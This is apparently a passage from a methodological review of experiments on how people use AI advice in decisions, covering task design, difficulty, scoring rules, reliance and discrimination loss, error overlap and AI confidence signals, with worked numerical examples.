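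A task can have a clear best decision and still not be worth studying. Hullman and colleagues imagine a study of election forecasts in which participants repeatedly decide whether to vote in a simulated election, and earn $0.25 each time their candidate wins. Their votes have no effect on the simulation. If each vote cost $0.25, the best decision would clearly be never to vote, and the share of people who voted would show only how many had misunderstood the task.

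### Four kinds of task

| Kind of task | What participants must know | Do they know things the AI does not? | What carries over to real decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial game | The rules | Only if the researchers arrange it | How people combine advice with known odds |
| Public dataset | What each fact means and how common each outcome is | Rarely, as both usually see the same facts | How lay people use such advice, but not necessarily how professionals do |
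| Everyday question | Common knowledge | Often, from experience and their own preferences | Similar choices with similar stakes |
| Expert work | A profession | Often, from context that is not in the data | The same profession's decisions on similar cases |

Games make it easiest to define a best decision. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) analyses experiments in which a random device selects one of two cages of coloured balls, and participants see a sample and say which cage it came from. Suppose both cages are equally likely, and two thirds of the balls in cage A are red but only one third in cage B. Someone draws three balls, putting each one back, and gets two reds. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the sample came from cage A is two thirds. An ideal decision-maker would choose A and be wrong a third of the time, so the researchers know exactly how well anyone could do. The card game built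 by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez has the same advantage.

Longer games may not have a clearly defined best decision. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), participants played six games with advice from AI agents at every decision point, and the researchers recorded each action and the final score. A final score reflects many moves, so researchers need to know the best action at each point to identify the bad ones.

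Public datasets contain real cases with recorded outcomes. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), participants predicted the risk posed by 50 criminal defendants. Because the researchers knew what had happened to each defendant, they could include a condition that showed the algorithm's assessment only when it was more accurate than the participant's own, which no court could do without knowing the outcome in advance. In real cases, however, judges make the decision. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020), which had MTurk workers predict reoffending, concedes that the task requires expert knowledge but defends it as reasonable for lay people, since juries consist of ordinary people. The comparison is weak because jurors hear evidence about a past act, whereas these workers had to predict a future one.

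*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) selected everyday tasks for being familiar, quick and personally meaningful. Familiarity helps ensure that failures come from using the AI and not from the task itself. Personal meaning keeps participants from accepting any result just to finish, but it also makes the best decision depend on their tastes, so people who want different things from a holiday plan can't be scored by the same rule. Questions with factual answers, such as the food myths that Mei and colleagues used, avoid this problem but give participants less reason to care.

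Expert work is the hardest to score. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), participants had 30 minutes to complete a data-science assignment with an AI coding agent. A company had given the same assignment to job applicants, who had several days and no AI. Neither a person nor the AI could do it adequately alone in 30 minutes. The researchers graded the finished work for completeness and valid reasoning. They also had participants repair a flawed plan or output in smaller tasks without AI, to measure their judgement separately from what the AI had produced.

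Researchers who try several tasks and keep the one with the largest effect will overestimate the AI's effect. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) guarded against this by taking 30 decision tasks from an earlier economics study, which had collected most of them from leading experts in the field. Each participant received ten of these tasks at random and had to answer two comprehension questions correctly before each one.

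### Setting the difficulty

AI assistance can only improve accuracy if people working alone score below the best attainable accuracy. Suppose an ideal decision-maker with the flight facts and the AI's answer would judge 80% of the flights correctly. Unaided participants scored 60%, so the AI could add at most 20 points, and it added 7. If they had scored 78% alone, even perfect use of the advice would have added only 2 points, which the experiment probably would not have detected. A small pilot without the AI shows whether unaided accuracy is well above guessing and well below the best attainable.

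Researchers can make a task harder by giving people more to work through or by telling them less. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024), in *When in Doubt!*, did both with 256 people on Prolific, who worked in pairs to find the most efficient of ten travel routes. Each person first chose alone. The pair then discussed the routes, saw an AI's suggestion, which was right for two of the three trips, and agreed on an answer. Raising the number of constraints from four to eight lowered the accuracy of the choices people made alone from 76% to 55%. Replacing exact facts about weather, traffic and seats with ranges or probabilities lowered it from 87% to 45%.

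With more constraints, the best route can still be worked out, so lower accuracy means people did worse at finding it. With vaguer facts, even an ideal decision-maker would sometimes pick the wrong route, so the fall to 45% doesn't by itself show that people reasoned worse. After discussion and advice, accuracy rose by 7 points on the trips with eight constraints and 3 points on those with four. All pairs had the AI, so some of this gain may have come from talking to a partner rather than from the advice.

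Researchers can also set the difficulty by selecting questions by hand. *Adjust for Trust* used school science questions chosen to be challenging but free of jargon. It also cut the options from four to two, the right answer and the most plausible wrong one, which raises the score for blind guessing from 25% to 50%. After such a selection, the AI's published accuracy on the full set no longer applies, so researchers should measure it again on the questions they kept.

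### Predicting the AI's answer is a different task

Some researchers avoid having to define a good decision by asking people to predict the AI's answer. That answer is always known, and people who can predict it presumably understand the AI. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca et al., 2020) tested whether this prediction task can stand in for making decisions with the AI's help.

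In two experiments, MTurk workers saw 24 pictures of meals. In one, 183 people predicted whether a simulated AI would classify a meal's fat content as above a given percentage. In the other, 102 people judged for themselves whether the fat content was above that percentage, most of them with the AI's recommendation. The explanations were either four pictures of meals that the AI had classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had detected.

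Most people who predicted the AI's answers (62%) preferred the explanations with similar meals, while most who saw explanations while making their own judgements (63%) preferred the ones with ingredients. People predicted the AI's answers correctly 64% of the time with both kinds of explanation, so the prediction scores did not indicate that decision performance would differ. But when people had to decide and the AI was wrong, they were right 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% with ingredients, the kind most of them preferred.

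The experiments were small, with 18 people deciding without the AI, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both and got the same main results. The two tasks are also scored differently. Someone who notices that the AI has mistaken churros for sweet potato fries must repeat the AI's error to score well at prediction, but reject it to judge the meal correctly. Prediction is suitable for testing whether people understand an AI, but it can't show whether the AI helps them decide.

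### Crowd workers or experts

Experts and lay people tend to err in opposite directions. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experts discounted advice even when it was better than their own judgement, while novices followed poor advice without enough scrutiny. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on investment advice, participants with less expertise were more susceptible to the AI on every behavioural measure. Those with more expertise moved less towards its advice but rated the AI higher on moral trust, so a questionnaire alone could have been misleading. Results from a crowd sample may therefore overstate how readily professionals would follow an AI's mistakes and understate how often they would reject its good advice.

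Recruiting experts takes far more time and money. For the sepsis experiment described below, the researchers drew on lists of almost 1,700 critical care physicians, offered them $75 each, and had 228 complete responses after seven weeks. The payments totaled about $17,000, and each person did about 18 minutes of work.

Studies that make claims about a profession still need some of its members as participants. Researchers can limit the cost by developing the design with crowd workers and repeating only the main comparison with a smaller group of professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends repeating studies with different groups in this way. It also recommends reporting participants' knowledge of the subject, of AI and of data analysis, and testing that knowledge instead of relying only on self-ratings.

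### Grading decisions that have no single right answer

Medical treatment is hard to fit into a decision problem. A researcher who studied patients whose condition was worsening made this point in a comment on Jessica Hullman (2024), *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making*. The possible actions range from hanging a bag of fluids to calling an emergency team, and nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared under another treatment.

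In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found a workable task in the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with fluids and with drugs called vasopressors. The researchers wrote up six complicated cases from real patients and limited the choice to between 14 and 16 treatments for the next four hours.

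Before the experiment, five specialists read the same descriptions that participants would see, without the AI's advice, and rated all 88 treatments from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). If their ratings of a treatment were within three points of each other, its score was the median. The specialists discussed the other 28 treatments until they agreed on a score for each. In each case, the one to four treatments with the highest score counted as optimal. This method grades a decision by the information available when the doctor made it, as Hullman and colleagues recommend, and not by whether the patient survived.

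Each physician treated four to six of the cases and had the AI's advice on all but one, chosen at random. The advice came in one of three forms:

| Advice | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

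None of the three forms of advice differed from no advice by more than chance could explain. Physicians given a single recommendation did better than those given options to avoid, and far better than the recommendation alone. The physicians who made decisions without advice had the AI on their other cases, which may have affected their unaided results.

Physicians could improve on the AI partly because the descriptions they read included physical examinations and scans that the AI did not have. They could also choose conditional plans that the AI could not recommend, such as giving some fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient did not respond. When the AI's recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a treatment one step away from it, and these choices were optimal much more often than those further away. A measure that records only whether people accept or reject advice would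 count all these choices as rejections. Sivaraman and colleagues added this analysis after collecting the data, so it needs confirmation.

By Hullman and colleagues' standard, the physicians still had too little information, because they could not tell how much weight the AI's advice deserved without knowing how accurate it was. Four of them wrote that they wanted to know this. The study also deliberately used hard cases. On the records of 6,928 patients, the AI's recommendations looked better overall than doctors' actual decisions, but this advantage disappeared in several groups of complicated cases. The low scores for following the AI's advice therefore don't apply to ordinary sepsis patients.

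The grades depend on the judgement of five people, and the result depends partly on how the researchers used those grades. They had planned to compare the ratings from 1 to 7 directly. In that analysis, the advantage of a single recommendation over options to avoid was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The evidence for it was much stronger when they counted only the top-rated treatments as correct (p = 0.002), or when they accepted any treatment that was top-rated or scored at least 6 (p = 0.005). Researchers who grade with a panel should choose the cut-off before they see the data and also report the result under the alternatives.

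## Measuring decision quality as utility

The specialists in the sepsis study rated each treatment from 1 to 7, which recorded how bad a poor choice was. Counting only the top-rated treatments as correct discards that information, because a treatment that is almost as good then scores the same as one likely to harm the patient. The share of right answers has this weakness in any task where some mistakes are worse than others, and it also doesn't separate good judgement from luck.

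### Unequal mistakes and lucky outcomes

Suppose participants decide whether to treat each of 100 patients, 20 of whom have a dangerous infection. They lose 10 points for each infected patient they fail to treat and 1 point for each healthy patient they treat. One participant treats nobody, is right about 80 patients and loses 200 points. Another treats all 20 infected patients and 30 healthy ones, is right about only 70 patients, but loses 30 points. An AI that made people more reluctant to treat could therefore raise their accuracy while making their decisions much worse.

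Luck made good decisions look like mistakes in the flight-booking example, and it can also make bad decisions look good. For example, suppose a device draws ten balls from a cage, putting each one back before the next draw, and 70% of the balls are red and the rest are black. One participant bets on red every time and another bets on black every time, for a point per correct bet. Betting on red earns 7 points on average and betting on black earns 3, but about one time in ten, the device draws five balls of each color and both participants earn 5 points.

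Researchers can remove this kind of luck by scoring each choice by its expected payoff, given what the participant saw:

utility of an action = sum over all states of (chance of the state, given the information) × (payoff of the action in that state)

A participant's utility is the average of this figure over all their decisions. The loss from a decision is the utility of the best available action minus the utility of the chosen one. The loss from each bet on black is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, whichever ball comes out.

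In a game, the researchers know the probability of each outcome. With real cases they usually know only what happened, so they average the payoffs over many cases until good and bad luck largely cancel out. Adding participants who judge the same cases doesn't reduce the effect of luck. In the flight study, everyone judged the same 24 cases, so an unlikely outcome in one of them would affect every participant's score.

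### Proper scoring rules

Some experiments ask participants for a probability instead of a choice. A scoring rule for probabilities is proper if people get their best expected score by stating what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score.

The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone believes that a patient has a 70% chance of recovering within a week:

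| Stated probability | Score if the patient recovers | Score if not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

This person does best by stating 70%. In general, if the chance of the event is p and the participant states r, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

Nobody can avoid the first term, here 0.21, because it comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The second term is the penalty for stating a wrong probability, and it is zero only when r equals p.

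A rule that looks just as reasonable can reward exaggeration. Suppose the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square. A participant who believed an event was 70% likely would receive an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for stating 70%, but only 0.30 for stating 100%. Participants who understood this rule would round almost every belief to 0% or 100%, so their answers would no longer show how sure they were.

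The apparent benefit of an AI can depend on whether researchers score probabilities or choices. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) in which people predicted whether criminal defendants would be re-arrested. Participants gave both a probability and a yes-or-no answer. With the AI's help, their probabilities scored better than those of people alone, but their yes-or-no answers scored about the same. No fixed rule connected the two kinds of answer, so researchers cannot infer one from the other. They should collect whichever kind the AI's real users would have to give.

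### Why the usual definition of appropriate reliance contradicts itself

Studies of AI advice often define appropriate reliance as accepting the AI's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong answer then counts as over-reliance, and rejecting a right one as under-reliance.

Suppose a participant and the AI disagree on 40 two-option cases, and the AI is right on 30 of them. The participant follows the AI on 36 and keeps their own answer on the other four, but the AI is right on three of those four. By the usual definition, the participant over-relied nine times and under-relied three times, so a researcher would conclude that they trusted the AI too much. But they got 28 cases right and would have got 30 right by always following the AI, so by that comparison they trusted it too little. Guo and colleagues point to several published experiments with this pattern,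 in which people with the AI did worse than the AI alone even though most of their losses came from accepting its mistakes.

The contradiction arises because the definition depends on the outcome of each decision. If nothing distinguishes the 40 cases from one another, the best policy is to always follow the AI, but under this definition that policy would count as ten instances of over-reliance. The definition also gives all mistakes equal weight, whether the AI was slightly less likely than the participant to be right or almost certainly wrong when the participant followed it.

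### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Guo and colleagues instead compare participants with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They assume that participants form an answer of their own, look at the AI's answer and then choose between the two. The ideal decision-maker sees the case and both answers, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. The framework has these parts:

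- The reliance level is γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own answer).
- The rational baseline is R₀ = max(H, AI), the expected payoff from always using people's own answers or always using the AI's, whichever is better.
- The rational benchmark, R, is the expected payoff of the ideal decision-maker, who chooses case by case.
- The value of rational complementation is Δ = R − R₀, the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case.
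- Behavioural performance, B, is the expected payoff of the participants' final decisions.
- The mis-reliant benchmark, Rᵐ, is the highest expected payoff open to someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the participants did.
- Reliance loss is (R − Rᵐ) / Δ, the part of the possible gain that participants lose by following the AI too often or too rarely.
- Discrimination loss is (Rᵐ − B) / Δ, the part they lose by following it on the wrong cases.

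The appropriate reliance level is that of the ideal decision-maker. Participants over-rely if their own level is higher and under-rely if it is lower.

As an example, take 100 cases with two options each, where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0. People alone are right on 65 cases and the AI on 75. They agree on 60 cases, and their shared answer is right on 50 of those. They disagree on the other 40, so exactly one of them is right each time. Participants can see that some of these cases are simple and others complicated:

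| Disagreements | Cases | AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| Complicated cases | 16 | 5 | 11 |

The baseline is 0.75, the accuracy of the AI alone. An ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on the simple cases and keep the person's answer on the complicated ones, which gives 50 + 20 + 11 = 81 right answers. The benchmark is therefore 0.81, the possible gain is 0.06 and the appropriate reliance level is 24/40, or 60%.

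Now suppose that participants follow the AI on 28 of the 40 disagreements, or 70%, and score 0.76. The best way to follow it 28 times is to do so on all 24 simple cases and four of the complicated ones. On those four, the AI would be right 4 × 5/16 = 1.25 times on average. On the remaining 12, the person would be right 12 × 11/16 = 8.25 times. The total is 50 + 20 + 1.25 + 8.25 = 79.5, so Rᵐ is 0.795 and the losses are:

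- reliance loss: (0.81 − 0.795) / 0.06 = 25%
- discrimination loss: (0.795 − 0.76) / 0.06 = 58%

The participants beat the AI alone by one point, so they achieved complementarity, but they captured only 17% of the possible gain. They lost most of the rest by following the AI on the wrong cases. Telling them that the AI is right 75% of the time would not help much, but warning them that it is weak on complicated cases might. The reliance level alone would not have revealed this problem, because someone who followed the AI on 28 randomly chosen disagreements would also have a 70% reliance level but would score only 0.72.

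Guo and colleagues express both losses in payoffs because a large error in the reliance level can be harmless. If the AI and the person had each been right on eight of the 16 complicated cases, following the AI more or less often on those cases would not have changed the expected score.

### Estimating the benchmark from real data

The example has only two types of disagreement, so the ideal choice is easy to find. In a real experiment, every hotel review or patient history may be unique, and researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right on cases exactly like it. If they treat each case as its own type, the ideal decision-maker chooses with hindsight, which in the example would mean getting all 40 disagreements right. The benchmark would rise to 0.90 and the discrimination loss from 58% to 73%, even though participants' decisions would be the same.

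Guo and colleagues treat the hindsight figure as an upper bound. To get a lower bound, they use an algorithm to group similar cases into clusters and find the best choice for each cluster. They then check the payoff from those choices on data they had set aside. More clusters bring the estimate closer to the true benchmark but increase the risk of fitting chance patterns.

They measure the uncertainty by repeating the calculations on many random resamples of the data. The uncertainty matters most when Δ is small, because both losses are fractions of Δ. In the worked example, an error of one point in the participants' score would shift the discrimination loss by 17 percentage points.

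Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments using the upper bound, and confirmed their conclusions with the lower bound. In Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that the benchmark barely exceeded the baseline, so participants had almost no chance of achieving complementarity, however well they used the advice. Researchers can check for this in advance by estimating Δ from the pilot they use to set the difficulty.

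The second experiment, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021), used questions from the American law school admission test. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations of the AI's answers brought no further improvement. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much, since they helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. In the reanalysis, participants did follow the AI too often in every condition, but nearly all of their loss was discrimination loss. Explanations that only change people's general trust in the AI would therefore leave most of that loss in place.

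In the re-arrest experiment, some participants saw the AI's prediction at once and others answered before seeing it. The two groups had similar scores, but the baseline was slightly higher for those who saw the prediction at once, so those who answered first came closer to what was possible. They had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss.

The framework covers only choices between the person's answer and the AI's. It does not fit a participant whose price estimate falls between the two, or the sepsis physicians who chose a treatment one step away from the AI's recommendation. Discrimination loss also combines misjudging the AI's chance of being right with misjudging one's own, and these errors need different remedies. Guo and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that in practice a change meant to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

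### Measures based on changed answers

Other researchers still look at whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, but compare this with what they would have answered alone. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, note that this requires a first answer from each participant, as in the staged reveal described earlier. In the CORA study, the usual definition would count 61 decisions as over-reliance because the AI and the physician's final answer were both wrong, but the physician had started with the right answer in only 17 of them.

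Schemmer and colleagues, in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), use two rates:

- relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right
- relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

For the CORA study, these are 110/171, or 64%, and 31/48, or 65%. In the worked example of 100 cases, they are:

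| | Always follows the AI | Participants | Ideal decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 75% | 76% | 81% |
| Reliance level | 100% | 70% | 60% |
| Relative AI reliance | 100% | 78% | 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | 0% | 43% | 73% |

The ideal decision-maker scores well below 100% on both rates, so a researcher who took 100% as the target would count ideal decisions as flawed. Compared with the ideal column, participants accepted correct advice almost as often as they should have, and their main weakness was giving up their own correct answers.

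Cabitza and colleagues use odds ratios instead. Their measure of automation bias divides the odds of abandoning a right answer for the AI's wrong one by the odds of keeping it. With N cases, of which participants wrongly switch on a and rightly hold on b, the formula is

[a / (N − a)] × [(N − b) / b].

In the worked example, participants who receive wrong advice abandon a right answer 8.5 times on average and keep it 6.5 times, for a reported ratio of 1.34. A value above 1 means that they gave up right answers more often than they kept them. A similar ratio for right advice divides how often people kept a wrong answer by how often they switched to the right one. It is 0.24 here, and values below 1 are good because they mean people corrected their answers more often than they stayed wrong.

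Researchers can use these measures without estimating a benchmark, which is an advantage when every case is unique. The measures also allow a fair comparison between two groups who see the same cases and AI answers, because the ideal is the same for both. Casolin and colleagues used the approach with 274 people to compare advice without explanations to advice with explanations based on important features, similar examples or both. None of the explanations improved any form of reliance. Explanations that contained examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to understand, yet people who saw them accepted more wrong advice. The rates don't measure whether that advice looked reasonable when participants accepted it.

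### Time, confidence and abstention

An AI that saves time can be useful even if it doesn't improve decisions. Someone who decides 40 cases an hour with 76% accuracy gets about 30 right. If an AI raises the pace to 60 cases an hour and lowers accuracy to 74%, the same person gets about 44 right but makes about six more mistakes. Which is better depends on how much harm a mistake does and how much an hour is worth, so the scoring rule should include both if time matters in the real task.

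Time also helps explain why people accept wrong advice. Casolin and colleagues describe five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who treat accepting advice without checking it as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to lose if the AI is wrong. The studies supported this view. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easy to understand, and people used them more often when good performance paid more. A participant who accepts an answer within two seconds may be deciding sensibly if a mistake costs only a penny.

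Recording confidence reveals differences between people whose answers are equally accurate. Suppose two participants are each right on 76% of cases, but one always states 76% confidence and the other always states 95%. Their Brier scores are 0.182 and 0.219. The difference of about 0.036 is the square of the gap between 95% and 76%, which matches the formula above.

Advice can also change confidence without changing the answer. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment in which 440 people judged their own decisions when a computer's recommendation disagreed with them. Advice labelled as coming from AI was linked to lower confidence, and the drop was larger among people who rejected the advice. These people would appear unaffected in a measure of reliance, although someone who keeps a right answer with less confidence may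 be quicker to abandon it later. Whether lower confidence is an improvement depends on how overconfident people were to begin with.

If participants may answer "I don't know", accuracy becomes ambiguous. One participant answers 40 of 100 cases and gets 36 right, which is 90% of the answers given but 36% of all cases. Another answers all 100 and gets 76 right. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2 and abstaining earns nothing, both score 28. Reducing the penalty to 1 point puts the second participant ahead by 52 to 32, while raising it to 3 puts the first ahead by 24 to 4.

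When a right answer gains g and a wrong one loses l, a person should answer only if their chance of being right is above l / (l + g), which is two thirds when l is 2 and g is 1. If researchers offer the option to abstain without giving it a payoff, each participant has to choose their own threshold. The researchers then cannot tell whether an AI that reduces abstention, as in the film-question experiments described earlier, has made people's decisions worse or only less cautious.

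### Stated trust and actual influence

Many researchers also ask participants how much they trust an AI, partly because they worry that algorithm aversion, a preference for human advisers over AI ones, might lead people to ignore useful advice. Musso notes in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* that it was unclear whether this preference affects how much people use the advice they get.

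Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes ran three experiments with more than 1,250 people, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. According to *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. They then made a provisional investment decision with real money at stake, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount they had invested.

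In all three experiments, the AI's recommendations changed participants' investments about as much as human advisers' recommendations did, even though participants said they preferred human advisers. In one experiment that also measured trust, participants who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human adviser, but the AI's advice influenced them no less than it influenced the others.

Distrust therefore seems to affect which adviser people pick more than how they treat advice once they have it. In these experiments, people received AI advice they might never have asked for. Where users have to seek out the AI's help, a trust questionnaire may still predict who does. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, from the American Marketing Association, summarises a meta-analysis that made a related distinction. It separated people who evaluate advice as bystanders from people who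 must decide whether to follow it, which matters because a bystander's rating is weak evidence of what a decision-maker will do.

The City St George's experiments measured influence, and Antipov notes that Musso and Kappes did not test whether the AI's recommendations were accurate or profitable. For amounts of money, a common measure of influence is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final amount − first amount) / (advised amount − first amount)

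Someone who first invests £40, is advised to invest £80 and settles on £60 has a weight of advice of 20/40, or 0.5. If the best amount was £50, they were £10 away from it both before and after the advice, so the AI influenced them without improving their decision. If the best amount was £70, the same change cut their error from £30 to £10. Researchers can tell these two cases apart only if the task has a defined best amount.

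## Setting how accurate the AI is and where it errs

Advice can influence people without improving their decisions, so an experiment's result depends heavily on how often the AI is right and which cases it gets wrong. Researchers can often set both. When they do, they should consider how accurate participants are without the AI, because the same AI can help one group a lot and another not at all.

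### Where the advice comes from

Researchers can run a trained model during the experiment, show answers previously recorded from a real model, or write the advice themselves and present it as an AI's.

Researchers can hardly avoid running a model when the advice depends on what the participant has just done. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had people fight a forest fire on a map, where every move changes which trees burn next. They trained a neural network on 150,000 simulated games so that it could assess any situation a player might reach. The advice then contains a real AI's mistakes, and researchers can measure how many there are and where they occur but can't choose either. Participants who reach different situations may also get advice of different quality.

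With recorded answers, every participant sees the same advice on the same case, and researchers can set the accuracy by selecting cases. Cohen and colleagues chose puzzles on which their models were right six times out of ten and left the answers unaltered. A real model made each mistake, but the mix of right and wrong answers is artificial. Participants also can't ask follow-up questions.

Simulated advice gives researchers the most control because they set the number, severity and timing of the errors. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) used it to study how people chose between targets in augmented reality. Over eight trials, the simulated AI suggested the best target five times, a middling one twice and the worst one once, in an order that varied between participants. The drawback is that randomly scattered errors give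 participants no pattern to learn, whereas a real model tends to fail on recognisable kinds of cases, such as flights in unusual weather, which its users can learn to watch for. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 15 used a real AI and 7 a simulated one. The review warns that simulated systems may not reproduce how real AI and its users behave.

### Accuracy relative to the participants' own

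Suppose people are right on 70 of 100 cases, the AI is right on 95, and their mistakes are unrelated. Someone who copies every AI answer scores 95%. Working alone, that person would get three or four of the AI's five mistakes right, so even perfect judgement about when to overrule it would add only 3.5 points. An experiment with this AI would mostly measure how willing people are to copy. The puzzles used by Cohen and colleagues came close to this situation, because unaided participants were right far less often than the AI. The groups with AI support scored about as well as they would have by copying.

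An AI can also be too weak. If it is right on 55% of yes-or-no questions and people are right on 70%, they should usually ignore it, and any influence it has will tend to make their decisions worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who doesn't notice that the AI's information partly repeats their own. When the overlap is moderate, the person and the AI together do better than either alone only if the AI's ability is within a middle range. Below that range, the harm from misusing the advice outweighs the benefit, and above it, the AI does better by itself. The range narrows as the overlap grows.

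Similar accuracy isn't enough, however, because the AI and the person may make the same mistakes. Take people who are right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and two AIs that are also right on 70. One AI is wrong on exactly the 30 cases that people get wrong, and the other is wrong on 30 different ones. The middle column shows what to expect if the errors were unrelated:

| | Same errors | Unrelated errors | Different errors |
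|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 49 | 40 |
| Only the person right | 0 | 21 | 30 |
| Only the AI right | 0 | 21 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Score with a perfect choice between the two answers | 70 | 91 | 100 |

Suppose a person and two AIs each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first AI gives the same wrong answers as the person, so they always agree and its advice can't change any decisions. The second AI errs only on questions the person gets right, so its advice could in principle raise the person's score to 100%. To reach that score, the person would have to know which answer to believe in each of the 60 disagreements. If they tossed a coin each time, they would get 30 of those right on average and still score 70%.

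*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures overlap by the excess joint error:

excess joint error = Pr(both wrong) − Pr(person wrong) × Pr(AI wrong)

This is 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 for the AI with the same errors and 0 − 0.09 = −0.09 for the AI with different ones. Researchers can calculate it from the unaided arm if they have the AI's answers to the same cases. In the earlier breakdown of the flight study, the unaided participant and the AI would both be wrong in 600 of 4,800 decisions, or 12.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.40 × 0.25 = 10% of decisions, so the errors overlap slightly more than expected by chance.

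*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives a limit on the correlation between two decision-makers' errors, above which no rule based on their confidence can beat the better of them. The limit gets lower as they become more accurate. In the paper's example, two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time probably gain nothing by combining their judgements if they trained at the same institution and their errors correlate at 0.80, but they can gain if their expertise differs and the correlation is 0.40. The exact limit depends on a simplified model, so it is better used as a warning than as a cut-off.

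Help from an AI can also make people's errors overlap more with the AI's. Suppose the AI is right on 70% of cases, and people working alone are also right on 70%, whether or not the AI is right. With its help, they are right on 79% of the cases where it is right and 49% of those where it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is still 0.7 × 79% + 0.3 × 49% = 70%, so comparing overall accuracy with and without the AI would show no effect. But they now catch only 49% of the AI's mistakes instead of 70%, which matters a great deal if their job is to check its work.

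Matching the AI's accuracy to the participants' suits experiments on how well people choose between their own answer and the AI's. To find out what a particular product does for its users, researchers should keep the product's own accuracy, even if it's 95%.

### An AI that signals its own mistakes

When a person and an AI disagree, the AI's stated confidence can help the person decide which answer to trust. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how much the quality of this signal matters. They recruited 110 people in the United States through Prolific and paid them $6 each for about half an hour. On each of 100 trials, participants watched moving dots in four colours for three seconds, with 150 dots in one colour and 100 in each of the others. They chose the most common colour and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then saw the AI's answer and confidence and could revise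 their own. After that they saw the correct answer.

Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each participant one of five AIs. Four were right on 66% of trials, which they considered high enough to be useful but not so high that people would follow the AI uncritically. These four differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC here is the probability that the AI is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.50, its confidence doesn't help tell them apart, and at 1, every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The AUC is different from calibration, because halving all of an AI's stated confidences would change its calibration but not its AUC.

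The fifth AI was right on only 55% of trials, about as often as unaided people in pilot studies, but had an AUC of 0.99.

Li and Steyvers also derived how well an ideal user would do. Let c be the person's accuracy alone, a the AI's accuracy, and d the gap between the AI's average confidence in right and wrong answers. They measure d in standard deviations, after converting each confidence x to its logit, ln(x / (1 − x)). Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and AUC = Φ(d/√2). The ideal user follows the AI whenever its confidence is above a certain switch-point, which gives

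accuracy with the AI = c[aΦ(r) + (1 − a)Φ(r + d)] + a[1 − Φ(r)],

where r = [logit(c) − logit(a)]/d − d/2.

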